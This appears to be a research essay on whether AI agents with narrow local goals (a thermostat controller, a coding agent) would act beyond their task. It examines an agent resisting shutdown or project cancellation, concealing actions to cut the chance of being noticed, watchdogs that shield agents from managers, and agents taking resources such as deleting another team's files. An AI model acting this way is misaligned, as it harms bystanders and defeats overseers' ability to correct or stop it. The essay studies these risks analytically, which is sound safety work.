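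Heylighen and Joslyn reject a common, stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. They argue that this version ignores buffering. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet usually finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment.

The room's simple controller does something similar with a heater that is either on or off. An open window and a cold front both reach the controller as heat loss, so they belong in the same row of the table. The controller only has to match the variety of effects at the boundary, which may be tiny compared with the variety of causes in the world. It can also respond repeatedly. If it can switch the heater once a minute, it can deliver 61 different amounts of heat in an hour.

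A new threat causes trouble when its effects don't fit any existing row. During a power cut, a controller that measures only the air temperature will respond as it would on a cold night and turn the heater fully on, which achieves nothing. To respond correctly, by switching to the battery, the controller must also measure the mains voltage. It still needs no information about the tree that caused the cut by falling on a line 40 km away.

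Heylighen and Joslyn point out that the variety of possible perturbations is unlimited, and they recommend maximising a system's internal variety to prepare for the unforeseeable ones. This can be done without expanding the system's territory, for example by adding a cooler, a spare sensor and a second heater to a room. But a designer who can't foresee the threats will find general-purpose abilities the most attractive, and these are harder to confine to the room. An agent that can hire contractors can respond to a broken heater, a broken window and many problems that nobody thought of, but it can also send the contractors to work on the power line outside.

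More responses don't guarantee better control either, since the law only sets a minimum. Fifty extra heaters would be no use in hot weather.

### Does a robust system have to expand?

Local defence looks promising so far, but there is an objection based on Flint's definition of an optimizing system as one that keeps moving towards its target despite perturbations. Many perturbations come from outside, so a system that controlled more of its surroundings would suffer fewer of them and be more robust. By this argument, optimizing systems, even the room's controller, should tend to take control of their surroundings.

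The last step doesn't follow. Flint's definition requires a tendency to move towards the target, which is different from a tendency to become more robust. The robustness it does require is always relative to some class of perturbations. *The ground of optimization* counts both a ball in a valley and a self-driving car as optimizing systems. Yet the ball no longer rolls to the bottom if someone turns it into a cube, and the car may cope with being in a different part of the road but fail if someone alters its memory.

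Flint also writes that every basin of attraction is finite, with an "outer rim" beyond which the system "dies". Nothing in the definition makes a system push its rim outwards. The tree in Flint's sealed region is robust enough to grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down, but it grows only to the maximum size its biology allows. The research wiki page *Defining optimization* accepts that even very simple systems with attractors, the states towards which they settle, count as optimizers, though dull ones. A ball that settles at the bottom of a valley is one such system, and there is little reason to expect it to extend its influence to the next valley.

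The idea of a system widening its own basin also has a technical difficulty. Because Flint's system includes the controller, the basin is a set of complete arrangements of room, heater and controller, and the laws of physics determine which arrangements belong to it. If the controller installs a second heater with its own cable, the system moves to a different arrangement in the same basin, farther from the edge. Taking it out of the basin now requires severing two cables instead of one. But the air is at 21 °C in both arrangements, so both are in the target set, and the definition implies no tendency to move from one to the other.

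If cables sometimes break, an agent that maximises its probability of success would prefer the room with two heaters. That preference comes from the maximising, and a thermostat satisfies the definition without maximising anything. The agent could also satisfy this preference by changing only the room.

The argument for expansion becomes much stronger if something keeps pushing the system to be more robust. Suppose a company runs thousands of these rooms and replaces the controller's design whenever a room gets cold, adding insulation after a hard winter and a battery after a power cut. Or suppose a developer trains many versions of a coding agent and keeps those that finish their tasks despite the most outages. In both cases, selection makes the systems more robust even if no individual system has that goal.

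This process has no obvious place to stop. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows that if a controller can hold a set of states, some controller can still hold it when the set of controls grows or the set of disturbances shrinks. So, leaving cost aside, a bigger heater or a calmer environment never makes the guarantee worse. But as Trodden and colleagues showed, a controller with limited power can't hold its target against disturbances of every size. As the easier problems are solved, the remaining failures will increasingly come from disturbances that no device at the boundary can absorb. Any further improvement would then have to come from acting outside.

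I think this reply succeeds for some disturbances and fails for others, depending on whether they have a maximum that local defences can meet.

 

Weather has such a maximum. The lowest air temperature recorded on Earth is about −89 °C, in Antarctica. At that temperature, the insulated room would need 110 × 50 = 5,500 watts of heating to stay at 21 °C. The highest is about 57 °C, which would require a cooler that removes 1,800 watts. A room with a heater and a cooler of these sizes and a reliable power supply could stay at 21 °C in any weather on record, so selection for surviving the weather could not improve it further.

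Natural selection sometimes seems to favour local defences like this. Turtles have been under selection to survive attacks for more than 200 million years, and they still rely largely on their shells. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because turtles cannot act on distant predators. People in Britain, who could, protected their sheep by exterminating the wolves.

At 1 °C outside, the insulated room uses 24 kWh a day, so a battery would have to store 720 kWh to cover a month-long power cut, and a longer cut would always be possible. A company that designed only for the cuts it had seen might stop at a week's storage. One that kept trying to eliminate the remaining failures would eventually run out of space for batteries in the room.

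Deliberate opponents are harder still to defend against, because they can look for gaps in the defences. Trodden and colleagues cite research in which attackers defeated a control scheme with arbitrarily small but carefully chosen disturbances. Their own results concern larger disturbances, which the operator can detect but still have no way to keep the system safe from. The landlord could defeat the controller without such care by demolishing the building, since no heater or battery would then keep the room at 21 °C. A controller selected to survive demolitions would have to stop the demolition crew.

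## When stopping a threat at its source beats local defence

How well local defence works depends largely on where a threat comes from, so it helps to sort threats by origin.

| Origin of the threat | Room | Codebase | Is there a local defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the target region | The heating element burns out | One of the agent's edits breaks a function | Yes: a spare element, or a saved earlier version of the code |
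| Failed supplies | A power cut | A volunteer deletes a library | Yes: a battery until it runs down, or a saved copy of the library |
| Natural hazards far away | A cold front, or an asteroid | A flood at the data centre | Against the cold front, but not the asteroid. Against the flood, only a copy of the code elsewhere |
| Decisions by the people in charge | The landlord turns the heating down to 16 °C to save money | Managers cancel the project | Only by overruling them, for example with a lock on the thermostat |
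| Reactions to the system's own acts | The landlord disconnects the heater because it keeps blacking out the building | The hosting company suspends the agent's account for flooding other servers with requests | Yes: drawing less current, or sending fewer requests |

The landlord is in two rows because the same person can threaten the room for different reasons. A landlord who wants to save money would turn the heating down whatever the controller did, whereas the controller itself causes the blackouts.

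Acting at the source may work better than a local defence, and safety engineers often prefer it. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists ten ways to prevent or limit injuries, from eliminating the hazard, through putting up a barrier, to healing and rehabilitating the injured person. Against a power cut, someone could similarly fell the trees beside the line, put a battery in the room, or rewarm the room afterwards.

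### A small push, ten years early

In the row of rooms described earlier, each room passed on only half of a disturbance, so acting far away achieved little. A small push to an asteroid, by contrast, has more effect the earlier it comes.

Suppose an asteroid is heading for the centre of the Earth and, for simplicity, travels in a straight line. To miss, it must be at least one Earth radius off course when it arrives. If a sideways push changes its velocity by *v*, then after a time *t* it is *v* × *t* off course, so the push must be at least

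*v* = R / *t*

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, which gives 2 cm/s. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, which gives about 7 m/s, or 365 times as much.

The European Space Agency's *May We Deflect an Asteroid?* (2004) considers an asteroid 200 m across, with a mass of about 10 billion kg. If we ignore the debris, a spacecraft hitting it at 10 km/s would need a mass of about 20 tonnes to deflect it ten years before it would reach Earth, and about 7,000 tonnes ten days before. The agency also considered an engine that pushes with a force of 2 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple. In ideal conditions, running it for 11 months could deflect the asteroid within ten years.

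The straight-line estimate is crude, because asteroids orbit the Sun. A push along the direction of travel changes how long each later orbit takes, and the shift builds up from one orbit to the next. Park and Mazanek, in *Mission Functionality for Deflecting Earth-Crossing Asteroids/Comets*, put the push needed a decade ahead at about 1 cm/s. For one hypothetical asteroid with an orbit of 1.84 years, they calculated that a push one orbit before impact would need to be 2.5 cm/s, while the straight-line formula gives 11 cm/s. They also report that the required push rises and falls during each orbit, so acting a few months earlier can sometimes require a larger push. Overall, though, deflection gets harder the longer one waits, as B612 Foundation's *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* also found.

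The advantage of acting early can be much larger than this. Astronomers once gave the asteroid Apophis a very small chance of hitting the Earth in 2036. It would first have had to pass through a narrow region of space, called a keyhole, during a close approach in 2029. The Earth's gravity would then have bent its path into a collision course. According to ESA, a shift of roughly 1 km before 2029 would have been enough to prevent this. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper about using a spacecraft's gravity to tow asteroids, puts the required change in velocity at 5 × 10⁻² m/s after 2029, but as little as 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s before 2020. The earlier change is 100,000 times smaller, at less than 2 millimetres per hour. Later observations ruled out the 2036 collision.

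Stopping a threat with a small early action requires a good forecast as well as small changes that grow. Astronomers can often make such forecasts for asteroids decades ahead. Small changes in the atmosphere also grow, and after a couple of weeks they can alter the path of a cold front, but nobody can work out which small change would keep the front away from a particular room. A system that was better at forecasting would therefore find more distant places where a small action could help it.

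### One repair for thousands of codebases

In software, acting at the source can take little effort because thousands of codebases share the same source. In March 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu removed 273 libraries from npm, a public archive of JavaScript libraries, after a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the name of one library. Among those he removed was left-pad, a few lines of code that pad text to a given length. Many thousands of projects depended on it directly or indirectly, and after its removal npm recorded hundreds of failures per minute.

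Another programmer published a working replacement within ten minutes, but under a new version number. Errors continued because a library in several dependency chains required exactly version 0.0.3. Pinning a dependency to one version protects code from unwanted updates, but here it made the failure harder to repair. npm eventually restored version 0.0.3 from a backup, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours.

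npm then promised to make it harder to remove a version that other libraries need. If it had done so a week earlier, none of those projects would have failed. For all of them together, one rule at the archive was surely cheaper than thousands of separate defences. But an agent looking after a single codebase could have saved its own copy of left-pad in a minute, while persuading npm to change its rules might have taken months. The agent's goal gives it no credit for protecting everyone else's code, so an action at the source can be a bargain for the world and still a waste of effort for the agent.

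A more recent attack shows how early a threat can be easiest to stop. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a library on which 174,000 other npm packages depend, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how they did it. About two weeks earlier, the attackers contacted the maintainer, posing as the founder of a real company. They set up a convincing online workspace and arranged a video meeting, where a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote access.

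npm removed the malicious versions after about three hours. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) told anyone who had installed them to go back to a safe version, replace any exposed passwords and keys, and search their systems for traces of the attackers. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency. A timely warning to one maintainer might have spared all of them this work.

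Two weeks before the axios attack, an agent would not have known which maintainer to warn. If its codebase used 500 libraries, paying the maintainers of each one $1,000 a year to improve their security would cost half a million dollars a year, most of it spent on libraries that nobody was going to attack. CISA recommends a far cheaper measure, a setting that blocks any version less than seven days old. It would have blocked both malicious versions of axios, although waiting only works if someone else examines new releases in the meantime.

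Other attacks get past local checks more easily. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm library. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. A check of this record alone would have accepted all of them.

A seven-day wait would probably also have failed against the 2024 attack on xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone had hidden a backdoor, a secret way into the computer, in two of its releases. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) described noticing odd symptoms over several weeks, including remote logins that took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Luckily, the releases had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux. Cybersecurity Dive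 reported that CISA officials afterwards urged companies that use open-source software to support its maintainers with money or developers' time. Such support addresses threats early and at their source, and a company that runs thousands of systems has much more reason to provide it than an agent with one codebase.

An agent whose goal is only to keep tests passing might have no reason to act against a backdoor, because the tests can keep passing while an intruder reads everything on the server. The backdoor threatens the goal only if the intruder might damage the code or the server. Deleting left-pad, by contrast, stopped some code from being installed.

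### What counts as a cost

Acting far away is better than defending locally when the extra protection outweighs the extra drawbacks. If a system's only goal is local, both are measured by how much they change the chance of missing the target.

Let *L* be the yearly chance of failure if the system relies on local defence. Let *D* be the chance that the original threat still defeats the goal after the system acts at the source, and let *q* be the chance that this action provokes a new threat that defeats the goal. Finally, let *k* be the extra chance of failure that comes from spending time and money on the distant action instead of on something else. While these probabilities are small, we can add them, and distant action pays if

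*L* − *D* > *q* + *k*

This formula leaves out harm to other people. Suppose the controller has two ways to protect its electricity supply. It could pay for a sturdier pylon, which would also protect 3,000 households, or it could tamper with the grid's controls so that, in a shortage, a hospital loses power before the room does. If *D*, *q* and *k* are the same for both plans, the goal gives the controller no reason to prefer the pylon.

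A local goal covers only the target region, so harm elsewhere can lower the score only if it later affects that region. For instance, the hospital's engineers might trace the fault to the controller and disconnect the room. The calculation would include their response as part of *q*, but it would leave out the patients' suffering. In practice, the two plans would probably differ in *q*, since buying people a pylon rarely provokes retaliation.

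The size of *q* can determine whether distant action is better than local defence. Suppose local defence leaves a 0.5% yearly risk of failure, distant action cuts this to 0.1%, and both require the same resources, so *k* is zero.

| Plan | Risk from the original threat | Risk from a provoked threat | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local defence | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Distant action that angers people | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
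| Distant action that few people mind | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The distant action reduces the original risk by four fifths, or 0.4 percentage points, so it breaks even with local defence if it provokes a new threat that adds a 0.4% risk. If the new threat adds 0.6%, the distant action makes failure more likely. If it adds only 0.1%, the distant action is clearly better than local defence.

### Provoking people, or hiding from them

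The provoked risk is roughly a product of two probabilities:

*q* = (chance that someone notices) × (chance that their response then defeats the goal)

The 0.6% in the table is a 60% chance of being noticed multiplied by a 1% chance that the response succeeds. If the system hides its action so that the chance of being noticed drops to 10%, *q* falls to 0.1% and the action becomes worthwhile for the system. The system could instead make itself harder to stop, perhaps by running copies of the controller in several data centres. If the chance of being noticed stayed at 60% but only one response in 600 succeeded, *q* would again be 0.1%. In both cases, the action does no less harm to others.

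Human attackers already try to avoid discovery. After users reported the malicious versions of axios, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. The xz backdoor seemed to include measures that made it harder to analyse. Neither attempt prevented discovery for long, but these cases are poor evidence that secrecy fails, because we only know about the attacks that someone noticed.

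Secrecy can also backfire. People tend to respond more severely to something that was hidden from them, and if that raised the second number from 1% to 6%, *q* would be back at 0.6%. The system may do better by asking first. A landlord who has agreed to a new power cable has little reason to disconnect it, so even a system with a purely local goal can have a selfish reason to seek permission, unless hiding is safer than asking.

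Greater capability could make distant action more attractive by helping the system conceal what it does or withstand the response, but it could also make distant action less necessary. If a cleverer controller reduced the risk under local defence from 0.5% to 0.15%, local defence would be safer than even the distant action that few people mind, which has a total risk of 0.2%. Which effect is larger probably depends on the threat. A capable system can bring the local risk from faults and bad weather close to zero. But if a landlord wants to demolish the building, being better at heating the room doesn't help, and the system might achieve much more by influencing the landlord skilfully.

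### Being switched off

The people in charge might switch the system off, replace it or change its target for reasons unrelated to its task, whether that task concerns the temperature of a room or the state of some tests. If the system treats everything that could prevent success as a threat, it will treat human correction as another threat that starts outside the task.

In a comment on Flint's essay about optimizing systems, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used Flint's definition to make an argument for AI risk. Shah measured an AI system's performance on a task by how quickly it reaches the target and how robust it is to perturbations. In his argument, people will give AI systems more economically useful tasks as the systems become more general. The systems will also become more robust, and may eventually withstand people's attempts to turn them off. If one of them pursued a target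 that nobody really wanted, people might be unable to stop it.

Shah wrote that this was possible, without claiming that it was inevitable. A good reply to any stronger claim is that a system can be robust to some kinds of perturbation without being robust to others, such as shutdown. Insulation, a battery and a second heater all help keep the room warm through the winter, but none of them stops the landlord from pressing the off switch. A coding agent can recover from failed tests, lost connections and deleted libraries, yet stop at once when a manager ends its run.

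Sometimes the extra step is small. Many servers run a watchdog, a program that restarts another program when it stops responding. A crude watchdog monitoring an AI agent restarts it whether it crashed or a manager stopped it, so a tool meant to protect against crashes also gives the agent some protection from managers. This is easy to fix, and common server tools already distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. It would be harder to fix if the agent learned the same behaviour in training, because nobody could read through its learned habits to check whether "keep going after interruptions" made an exception for interruptions by people.

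An agent that deliberately compares risks could reach the same result in a different way. It would count being switched off as a risk to its goal only if that made success less likely. The codebase goal doesn't depend on who maintains the code. If the managers plan to replace the agent with a better one, the tests are more likely to pass after the replacement, so the agent has a reason to cooperate. If they plan to cancel the project, it has a reason to stop them. Experiments in which models faced replacement or shutdown give some evidence of whether real systems act on such reasons. The agent would also have to consider the provoked risk, which could be very high here, since managers would be much more determined to switch off an agent if they found that it had tried to prevent them.

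## Taking resources from places the goal does not mention

An AI system may also act outside the target region to get resources, even when nothing there threatens its goal. The coding agent that deletes another team's files does so because it needs their disk space.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that more resources would help with almost any goal, so capable systems with quite different goals should all tend to gather them. Bostrom called this tendency instrumental convergence. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model. The model suits the study of local goals because an agent in it can be completely indifferent to part of the world.

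### Separate regions, one pool of resources

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. Each region *i* has a state *s*_i, and at each time step the agent chooses an action *a*_i for it. The region's next state depends only on these two things:

next *s*_i = T_i(*a*_i, *s*_i)

The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it divides some of the pool among the regions, and the share a region receives determines which actions are available there. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The next pool contains what the agent held back plus what the regions returned or produced. Resources can be energy, matter, or machines and techniques for turning one resource into another. The model can represent space travel by making every action in a remote region useless until the agent has used the resources needed to get there.

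When the agent stops, its score is the sum of separate scores for the final states of the regions:

U = U_1(*s*_1) + U_2(*s*_2) + … + U_n(*s*_n)

The agent knows all the rules and chooses a strategy (a complete list of actions and allocations) that gives the highest possible score. It is indifferent to region *i* if U_i is the same number for every state of that region. An agent with a local goal is indifferent to every region except one. Since only final states count, a goal of keeping a room at 21 °C all winter would fit the model only if the room's state included a record of past temperatures.

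A null action in a region gives the agent nothing beyond the resources it put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that returns everything the agent puts in and, at some point, something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources from the agent. For example, deleting another team's files is a free lunch because it uses no disk space and frees some.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", because the panels later generate as much energy as was used to build them. Their formal definition is stricter and requires every time step to return all the resources put into it. The panels therefore qualify only if one time step covers both building them and recovering that energy.

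### When the agent may take, and when it must

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region and has an optimal strategy, one that no other strategy beats. Suppose also that the region offers a cheap lunch requiring only resources that this strategy leaves unused. By Theorem 1, some optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. The proof adds the lunch to the original strategy. This leaves at least as many resources for everywhere else, and changes inside the region don't affect the score, so the combined strategy scores the same as the original.

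Theorem 2 adds the condition that the resources are useful. Let *u* be the best total score the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose some plan for the other regions would score more than *u*, and a cheap lunch in this region would supply the resources the plan needs without interfering with it. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from this region.

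To see why, let *c* be the region's own score, which never changes because the agent is indifferent to the region. Following the better plan and eating the lunch gives a total above *u* + *c*. Any strategy that takes nothing from the region can't use the region's resources elsewhere. It therefore scores at most *u* elsewhere and at most *u* + *c* in total, so it isn't optimal.

The difference between "some" and "every" matters in practice. If the server's disk is half empty, the coding agent's tests run equally well whether it deletes the other team's files or leaves them alone. Both strategies are optimal, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent will follow. If the disk is full and those files are the only thing the agent can remove, every optimal strategy deletes some of them. The slightest preference for leaving other people's files alone would protect them in the first case,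 but in the second it would have to outweigh the benefit of running the tests.

Theorem 3 gives the size of preference needed. Let Δ be the difference between the region's highest and lowest possible scores, which measures how much the agent could care about what happens there. If the plan for the other regions scores more than

*u* + Δ

then every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region. Even if taking them moved the region from its best state to its worst, the agent would lose at most Δ there and gain more than that elsewhere.

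### Burning bits for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. At each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, whether 0 or 1. This yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip a bit between 0 and 1. The score is the number of 1s at the end, with each 1 weighted by its region.

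One example has two regions of four bits each. Region A starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point. Region H starts as 1011, and its bits are worth nothing. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent uses only region A, it has to burn one of A's bits for each bit it flips. It can burn the first bit to flip the second and the third to flip the fourth, which gives X1X1, a score of two. If it also uses H, it can reach four.

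| Step | Action in H | Action in A | H afterwards | A afterwards | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1011 | 0000 | 0 |
| 1 | Burn a bit | None | X011 | 0000 | 1 |
| 2 | Burn a bit | Flip a bit | XX11 | 1000 | 1 |
| 3 | Burn a bit | Flip a bit | XXX1 | 1100 | 1 |
| 4 | Burn a bit | Flip a bit | XXXX | 1110 | 1 |
| 5 | None | Flip a bit | XXXX | 1111 | 0 |

Burning H's bits is a free lunch, and the four units of energy it yields raise the score from two to four, so the conditions of Theorem 2 hold. Every optimal strategy here destroys all of H, because flipping all four of A's bits takes four units of energy and burning any bit in A would leave fewer to flip.

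The agent might also care about H. If each 1 in H is worth *w* points, the best results are as follows.

| Value of each 1 in H | Final state of A | Final state of H | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | Four 1s | Four burnt bits | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Three 1s, one burnt bit | Two 1s, two burnt bits | 3 + 2*w* |
| More than 1 | One 1 | Four 1s | 1 + 4*w* |

Theorem 3 covers only the first row. H's score can range from 0 to 4*w*, so the theorem applies when 4 > 2 + 4*w*, or *w* < 0.5. But the agent still burns part of H when *w* is 0.8. When *w* is above 1, the agent instead sacrifices A's bits to turn H's only 0 into a 1. Leaving H as 1011 is optimal only when *w* is exactly 1, and even then it ties with another choice.

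This is a serious problem if people live in H and like it as it is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will reshape a region to suit its preferences about that region or, if it has none, consume the region's resources to pursue its goals elsewhere.

### Would a powerful agent leave people alone?

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that powerful AI systems would have no need to compete with humanity, because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent that can harvest the asteroid belt can harvest the Earth too. To show that it would leave the Earth alone, one has to show that harvesting the Earth would use more resources than it yields, however abundant resources are elsewhere, and people already extract a surplus from the Earth every day. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day (about 3 kilowatt-hours) and holds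 about another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter (about 28 kilowatt-hours).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes the same reply on a larger scale in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If an AI system enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, it would lose only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a gap to light the Earth. That is the same fraction as $77 out of $170 billion. But someone with $170 billion doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it, and a system that doesn't care about the Earth has no reason to give up even this small fraction of its energy.

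The reply works for an agent that can always use more energy. The essay relies on what it calls an "implicit lemma" that some system will want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. One reason it gives is that if a company's AI ran off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. That may be a good prediction about companies, but it doesn't follow from the AI's goal.

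With insulation, the room in this report uses 24 kilowatt-hours a day when it is 1 °C outside. Given the paper's figure for sunlight, supplying that would take about 43 square metres of panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight into electricity. The controller would also need storage for dark days and might benefit from spare panels, but heating the room gives it no use for a second hectare.

Abundance also matters more for local goals than the Bit Universe suggests. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent burns all of H's bits, or all but one, if it cares about every region except H and those regions contain enough 0s to flip. An agent with a local goal instead cares about only one region.

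Suppose A is still 0000 and is the only region that counts, but there are a thousand regions like H. Together they contain 4,000 bits, and the agent needs to burn only four. It has to get them somewhere, but no particular region has to supply any. Now apply Theorem 2 to a single H. The best score without it is four, because the other 999 can provide the energy. No plan beats that, so the theorem no longer implies that the agent must touch this H.

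So Tipler's argument is partly right about local goals. But indifference does not protect H, because burning all 4,000 bits would also score four. An agent with limited time will probably take whatever is closest and easiest to get. For the coding agent, the nearest disk space holds another team's files, even though there is plenty of empty space elsewhere.

### No neighbours, no resistance

In this model, what happens in one region can affect another only through the agent's pool of resources. Smoke from H can't drift into A, and the people in H can't cross the border to stop the agent. The model therefore excludes the threats described in the previous section. For example, the controller could drain the building's electricity, and the landlord would have no way to disconnect the controller.

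A small change to the Bit Universe gives the agent a reason to leave H alone. Suppose the people in H respond to any burning by destroying three of A's bits. If the agent burns anything in H, A can finish with at most one 1, but if it leaves H alone, A can finish with two. The model can include some obstacles, such as a fence around H that takes energy to break, because these are part of H's own rules. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model handles other agents only by assuming that the agent can somehow predict the results of its actions wherever they occur.

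Benson-Tilsen and Soares also considered whether agents would trade for resources instead of taking them. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had each argued that intelligent systems would cooperate with people because cooperation benefits those systems. In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would. They accept that the gains from trade could make an agent cooperative if it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but those gains wouldn't restrain one that nobody could stop from rearranging the Earth.

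MIRI makes a related point about comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle only compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show that trading with people is more profitable than taking their land.

How much the agent must take also depends on how far it is from fully achieving its goal. If region A starts as 1111, it already has the maximum score of four without H, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Theorem 1 still does, so burning H is one optimal strategy, but leaving it untouched is another. If A starts as 1101, every optimal strategy burns at least one of H's bits, and the agent has no use for the other three.

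Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, prove a more general version of this point. If an agent gains new options while its old ones remain available at the same value and no extra cost, the best result it can expect stays the same or improves. They add that acquiring resources in the real world takes time and can provoke a response, so it rarely adds options while leaving the old ones unchanged.

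A room at 21 °C that is certain to stay there would be like region A at 1111. Real rooms are never quite certain to stay warm, so a small goal may never be fully satisfied. The model can't represent this uncertainty directly because it contains no chance events.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the power-seeking theorems support fears of an AI catastrophe. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that such fears depend on the very strong claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue certain aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power is useful isn't enough to establish this claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too.

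Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, since people already knew that an agent with no concern for them would treat them badly. Thorstad compares this to grinding coffee beans without worrying about their welfare, and thinks the interesting question is how agents that do care about humanity would act.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares said that the theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found the informal argument obvious. For local goals, the indifferent agent is the one to worry about, because a goal about a single room assigns no value to anything else. But Thorstad's bank example does show a real gap, because an agent may care about the neighbours even if its goal assigns them no value. The theorems apply to a coding agent only if passing the tests is all that drives its choices, or if its other concerns are too weak to matter.

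Theorem 3 covers agents that care about people to some extent. Thorstad objects that it only describes ordinary trade-offs, since everyone sometimes moves resources to where they will do more good. To conclude from this that humans would lose control, the paper would have to show that an agent is likely to face trade-offs that are both catastrophic and attractive to it, and it doesn't. Moral philosophers have also studied such trade-offs for decades and proposed many ways to rule out the worst of them, such as absolute limits on what one may do for the greater good.

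This seems correct about catastrophe. In the universe with a thousand regions like H, the agent needed 0.1% of the bits. But an agent that takes resources from outside its task can do a lot of damage without disempowering anyone, as happened to the team that lost its files. The philosophers' limits help only if developers can get the agent to follow them.

A third objection is that the designers could give the human region a large weight, so that resources flow into it from elsewhere. The table of weights shows why this isn't enough. When each 1 in H was worth more than one point, the agent did put resources into H, but it used them to replace 1011 with 1111. A large weight gives the agent more reason to raise its own measure of how well H is doing, which may not match what the people there want.

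Thorstad could respond that the designers should reward the right thing, for example by giving the agent *v* points only if H is still 1011 at the end. Leaving H alone then scores 2 + *v*, while taking from it scores at most 4, so H is safe whenever *v* is more than 2. This works in a universe where four digits describe everything people care about. In the real world, its success depends on whether designers can specify, or an AI system can learn, what the system should leave alone.

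Thorstad also suggests several simple repairs. Designers could limit the agent's score or make the agent averse to risk. They could also have it estimate the probability that people would consider an action morally non-catastrophic, then either multiply the action's value by that probability or ignore actions whose probability is too low. This might stop an agent from dismantling the biosphere if its estimates were good, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the files, because almost nobody would call their loss a catastrophe. An upper limit doesn't help either, since a local goal already has one. For example, the agent that blacked out its building for an extra 0.1 percentage points could not score above 100%.

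The last objection is that the theorems describe a wise fool, an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple-minded to understand why it shouldn't. AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so it would be odd to assume that far more capable ones couldn't. But an agent can understand a reason without acting on it, as a fraudster usually knows that fraud is wrong. In the model, the score represents only what determines the agent's choices, not everything it knows. Thorstad accepts the distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation, but wants an argument that motivation would be deficient enough to lead to disaster. The theorems can't provide that argument because they take the agent's values as given.

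Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), leaves out the regional model but describes more precisely how an agent's values would have to go wrong. The agent might treat human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or value some other goal so highly that the gains it could realistically make toward that goal would outweigh the disempowerment. Thorstad finds little evidence that developers will deploy agents with either fault.

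These two faults correspond closely to the two sides of Theorem 3. In the first, Δ is too small, and in the second, the possible gain over *u* is too large. A local goal limits the second fault. If the room already has a 99% chance of staying warm, and success is worth one point, no plan can gain more than 0.01 points. The agent would therefore reject any plan whose harm to the neighbours it counted as worse than 0.01 points. An agent that did not care about the neighbours at all would have no such reason to give up even that small gain.

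### When seeking power is predictable

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reached a more mixed conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney objects that the regional model assumes too much about the environment, including separate regions and particular rules for resources, to support a claim about agents in general. Tarsney's own model is more abstract. An agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Its power is the range of probability distributions over these outcomes that it can bring about.

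Tarsney represents ignorance about what an agent wants by giving it random preferences that favour no outcome in advance. If one option lets the agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may give something up or take some risk to get it.

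This stronger result also covers local goals, because it requires only that the agent prefer some outcomes to others. But it doesn't apply if the agent could already guarantee a warm room, because nothing can make that outcome more likely, as in the earlier case of region A at 1111.

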